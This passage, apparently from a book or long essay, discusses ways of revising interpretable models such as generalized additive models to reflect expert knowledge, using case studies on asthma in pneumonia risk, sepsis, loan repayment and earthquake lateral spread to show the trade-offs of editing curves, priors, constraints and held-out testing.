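Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, show that one request can lead to technically different revisions. Suppose that a public official wants a model's predicted chance of funding a project to rise with the local population. An analyst could add or remove training cases, penalise models that break the rule during fitting, or consider only models that obey it. Editing the finished model is another option. For the asthma term, the main choices are:

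| Revision | Applied to asthma | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the fitted term | Set it to zero or a positive value | Related terms stay as they were |
| Impose a direction and refit | Forbid a negative term | Related terms can absorb the pattern |
| Change the prior | Start from the belief that asthma raises risk | A large dataset outweighs the belief |
| Change the inputs | Remove asthma and refit | Related terms can absorb the pattern |
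| Collect new data | Observe asthmatic patients who stay at home | Arranging this would be unethical |

The difference between editing and refitting is easiest to see with two inputs. Suppose that a linear risk score has a coefficient of −0.4 for asthma and −0.2 for wheezing, and that half of the patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 5% of the others. If a doctor sets the asthma coefficient to zero, wheezing keeps its −0.2, so many asthmatic patients still get a lower score. If an analyst instead removes asthma from the data and refits the model, the coefficient for wheezing becomes

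−0.2 + (−0.4) × (0.50 − 0.05) = −0.38

In the model refitted without asthma, the wheezing term captures part of the asthma pattern, so the model now also underestimates the risk of patients who wheeze for other reasons. Forbidding a negative asthma coefficient has the same result, because the best allowed value is zero. Keeping asthma in the model during fitting and deleting its term afterwards is therefore better here. Caruana and colleagues centre each term to average zero across the training data, so deleting one does not shift the average risk score.

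Deleting a single term can also do harm. In a simulation in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025), two closely related inputs had mirror-image curves that almost cancelled out. If such curves add 0.5 and −0.5 to a patient's score, deleting the first lowers the score by half a point, although the two inputs together had almost no effect. An expert who looked only at the first curve would not expect this harm.

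A prior is a more moderate way to include a belief, because the data can overrule it. In the simplest case, the new coefficient is a weighted average:

new coefficient = (data estimate / s² + belief / t²) / (1 / s² + 1 / t²)

Here s is the standard error of the data estimate and t measures how unsure the expert is. Suppose that the data give asthma a coefficient of −0.40 with a standard error of 0.1, and a doctor believes that the right value is 0.50, give or take 0.3. The combined estimate is −0.31, which is still negative. The doctor would have to be sure of the 0.50 to within about 0.11 to bring the estimate up to zero. With four times as many patients, the doctor's original belief would move the coefficient only to −0.38. Priors are useful when data are scarce, but the asthma data are plentiful and estimate a different quantity from the one the doctor has in mind.

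An expert can also ask for a curve of a certain shape and have an algorithm search for an accurate model that has one. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a blood pressure curve that jumps at about 60. The algorithm found an equally accurate model in which the curve only fell. When a user drew a curve that no accurate model had, the algorithm returned the closest curve from an accurate model, which still had a small jump. The user can judge how much the request conflicts with the data from the size of the remaining difference, which they couldn't do if they edited the curve directly.

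Changing the inputs works best when the expert can add what is missing. In a model like the readmission model, a doctor could also ask for new groups, for example to let the effect of a long stay differ between patients with and without asthma. But regrouping patients cannot supply outcomes that nobody observed. Caruana (2017) points out that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical because it would mean withholding treatment. Experiments are easier to arrange in other fields. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system that keeps several candidate models and chooses the next experiment by how informative it is expected to be.

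### Editing curves with GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit additive models without writing code. A user selects part of a curve and can drag it, flatten it, join its ends with a straight line, delete its effect, or make it rise or fall throughout with as little change as possible. One panel shows how the edit affects accuracy, both overall and for the patients in the selected range. Another shows how those patients differ from the rest, and a third records every edit.

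A doctor on the team used it on a model that predicts whether children in hospital need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, built from the records of 26,564 children, had an AUROC of 0.865. Its predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F, but the doctor saw no physiological reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F, so the team smoothed the peak away. They also flattened a dip in predicted risk between 103°F and 104°F. The dip might have reflected doctors waiting to see whether medicine would reduce the fever, and it could have made very feverish children look healthier than they were.

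Medical knowledge also limited the edits. The team could have replaced a bumpy stretch of the breathing-rate curve with a straight line. They chose a smaller change because the line would have removed a plateau that the doctor recognised, since children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe moderately fast without having sepsis.

Other edits reflected values more than knowledge. Very low blood pressure readings are often measurement errors, but the team raised the predicted risk for them because the doctor preferred false alarms to missed cases of sepsis. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because false alarms are more harmful there.

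The team also edited the pneumonia model, deleting the effect of asthma and removing a sudden fall in predicted risk after the age of 100. An earlier paper, *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), reports that boosted trees and random forests showed the same fall, but that it was harder to detect in them. Removing the fall reduced accuracy by 0.0004, or two of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. The edit affected only 28 patients, including those two, and the 28 were disproportionately women. As with the reoffending models, the effect on a small group was larger than the overall accuracy showed.

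In both medical examples, the 5,000 patients came from the model's training data, so the accuracy panel did not show how the edits would affect new patients. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there. Until someone reports results from such a trial, the claim that the edits made the model safer rests on the doctors' judgement.

Seven data scientists also tried GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans. All seven gave it the top rating for enjoyment, and their ratings for ease of use averaged 6.1 out of 7. All of them had seen counterintuitive patterns in models at work. Two needed to remove such patterns because American lenders have to explain refusals to applicants. The participants were volunteers who already used additive models, and the study measured their opinions of the program but did not test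 whether their edits improved the model.

The study's most informative result is how much the participants disagreed. In the loan model, the predicted chance of repayment rose as debt grew from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level until 8%, and then fell. The researchers suggested raising the low section at the start. Five participants thought this section made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised it anyway, one to make the relationship run in a single direction and the other to avoid penalising people without debt. Another only smoothed it, and another wanted to consult a finance expert first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

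### An edit that spoiled more predictions than it corrected

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, measured the effect of making a model agree with physics. The model predicts where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, using data from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand. Sliding is more likely where groundwater is close to the surface, but the model lowered the predicted risk for groundwater less than 0.7 metres deep. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and two of them had slid. The model also gave low scores to some sites with strong shaking.

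The engineers replaced the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance from a river with simple shapes that agreed with physics. They also replaced the least plausible parts of three interactions. On the test sites, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong.

Hsiao and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because the edited model's reasoning is sounder. One site near a river shook hard but did not slide. The original model predicted this correctly, and the edited model did not. The engineers argue that the original was right for the wrong reason, and that something missing from the data, such as soil type, probably kept the ground in place.

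If they are right about the soil, the strange scores helped the model predict because they reflected soil type, which the model lacked. The edited curves may correctly describe the effect of shallow groundwater on a given soil, but a model without soil type predicts best if its groundwater curve also reflects which soils tend to be wet. In the same way, the coefficient for a mother's schooling absorbed part of the effect of IQ when IQ was missing. Measuring soil type and adding it to the model would be a better revision than redrawing the curves. The edited model might still predict better than the original in a city where wet ground has different soil, but Hsiao and colleagues tested it only in Christchurch.

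Edits can also improve predictions. One of the data scientists who tried GAM Changer reported that, in earlier work, removing small bumps and making curves only rise or only fall had made models more accurate in deployment. Such edits should help when the bumps are noise, but an expert looking at a curve cannot always tell whether a bump is noise, a substitute for a missing input or a real effect.

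### Surprises that may be true

The pneumonia model's predicted risk jumps at about age 86. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues suggested that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump might be an artefact of the model. They proposed fitting the model to other samples to see whether the jump persisted. In 2022, Wang and colleagues smoothed it away so that patients just under 86 would not miss out on care. They do not report running that test first. The edit may well protect those patients, but if doctors were treating older people less actively, it also removed one of the most important findings in the data from the model.

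Most surprising relationships are probably false. In the stroke study, GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 relationships in the unaltered models that medical knowledge would not predict. Liu and Yang tested each one on patients who joined the trial later, and counted it as confirmed if it had the stated direction and was statistically significant. Only 11% were confirmed, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. An expert who rejected the whole list would usually have been right, but would have rejected about 66 relationships that had some support in the new data. Checking for significance in the training data helped to identify these, as 33% of the relationships that were significant there were confirmed in the later patients.

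Experts' explanations for a surprising result can be wrong too. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that finds the tops of severe storms in satellite images. The model's curve for brightness had an odd spike among dark areas. The researchers first thought that the model was using the shadows of storm clouds, but they had the image to check and found that the spike came from something else. Nobody has reported a similar check of the intensive-care explanation for asthma, although many people find it convincing.

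Editing a coefficient also changes what it can be evidence for. Suppose a doctor sets the asthma coefficient to 0.3 and the hospital publishes the model. A second doctor reads that asthma raises the risk, which agrees with medical training, and trusts the model more. The agreement is not evidence for the model, because the 0.3 came from the same training. If a third doctor then cites the model as evidence that asthma is dangerous, the doctor is using a belief to support itself, and readers could not detect this mistake from the formula.

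Constraints, such as the one on the placement effects in the readmission model, raise a milder form of the same problem. Choosing among equally accurate models by how plausible they look does too.

### Records, new data and experiments

A record of edits lets later readers tell which parts of a model came from data. GAM Changer saves the model after each edit, with the time and a note where the user can give the reason. It also prompts the user to confirm every edit before saving the final version. One data scientist in the study thought auditors could use this history. The history is useful only if it stays with the model, so a published table of coefficients should mark the ones somebody set by hand and give their original values.

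Deciding in advance what counts as a fault makes criticism less arbitrary. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, for a model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care within three days. Two senior doctors and the model's developer agreed on a list of possible problems before they inspected the model. For each curve and heatmap, they then recorded any problems and decided together whether to remove it. The final model used 67 inputs.

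The team tested the model on the most recent patients, who had been held out of training. Its AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.681 for an earlier version with 80 curves that nobody had inspected. Removing the doubtful curves therefore barely lowered the AUROC, though this does not show that the remaining curves are correct. The team also tested the approach on records from an American hospital, but they retrained the model there first, so that test supports their choice of inputs more than the particular curves the doctors had approved.

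Held-out data are a good test of an edit meant to remove noise. If a bump in a curve is due to chance, a model without it should predict new patients at least as well. The experts must not look at the held-out results while editing, or they will start to fit the model to those patients too.

The same test would give the wrong answer about asthma. The held-out patients went to the same hospitals and received the same intensive care, so a model that gave asthmatics a high risk would predict their deaths less accurately than the original. Researchers could judge that edit by comparing asthmatic patients who arrived when intensive care was full with similar ones who arrived when it had free beds. If the first group died at a higher rate, that would support Caruana and colleagues' explanation and help to replace the guess of zero with an estimate.
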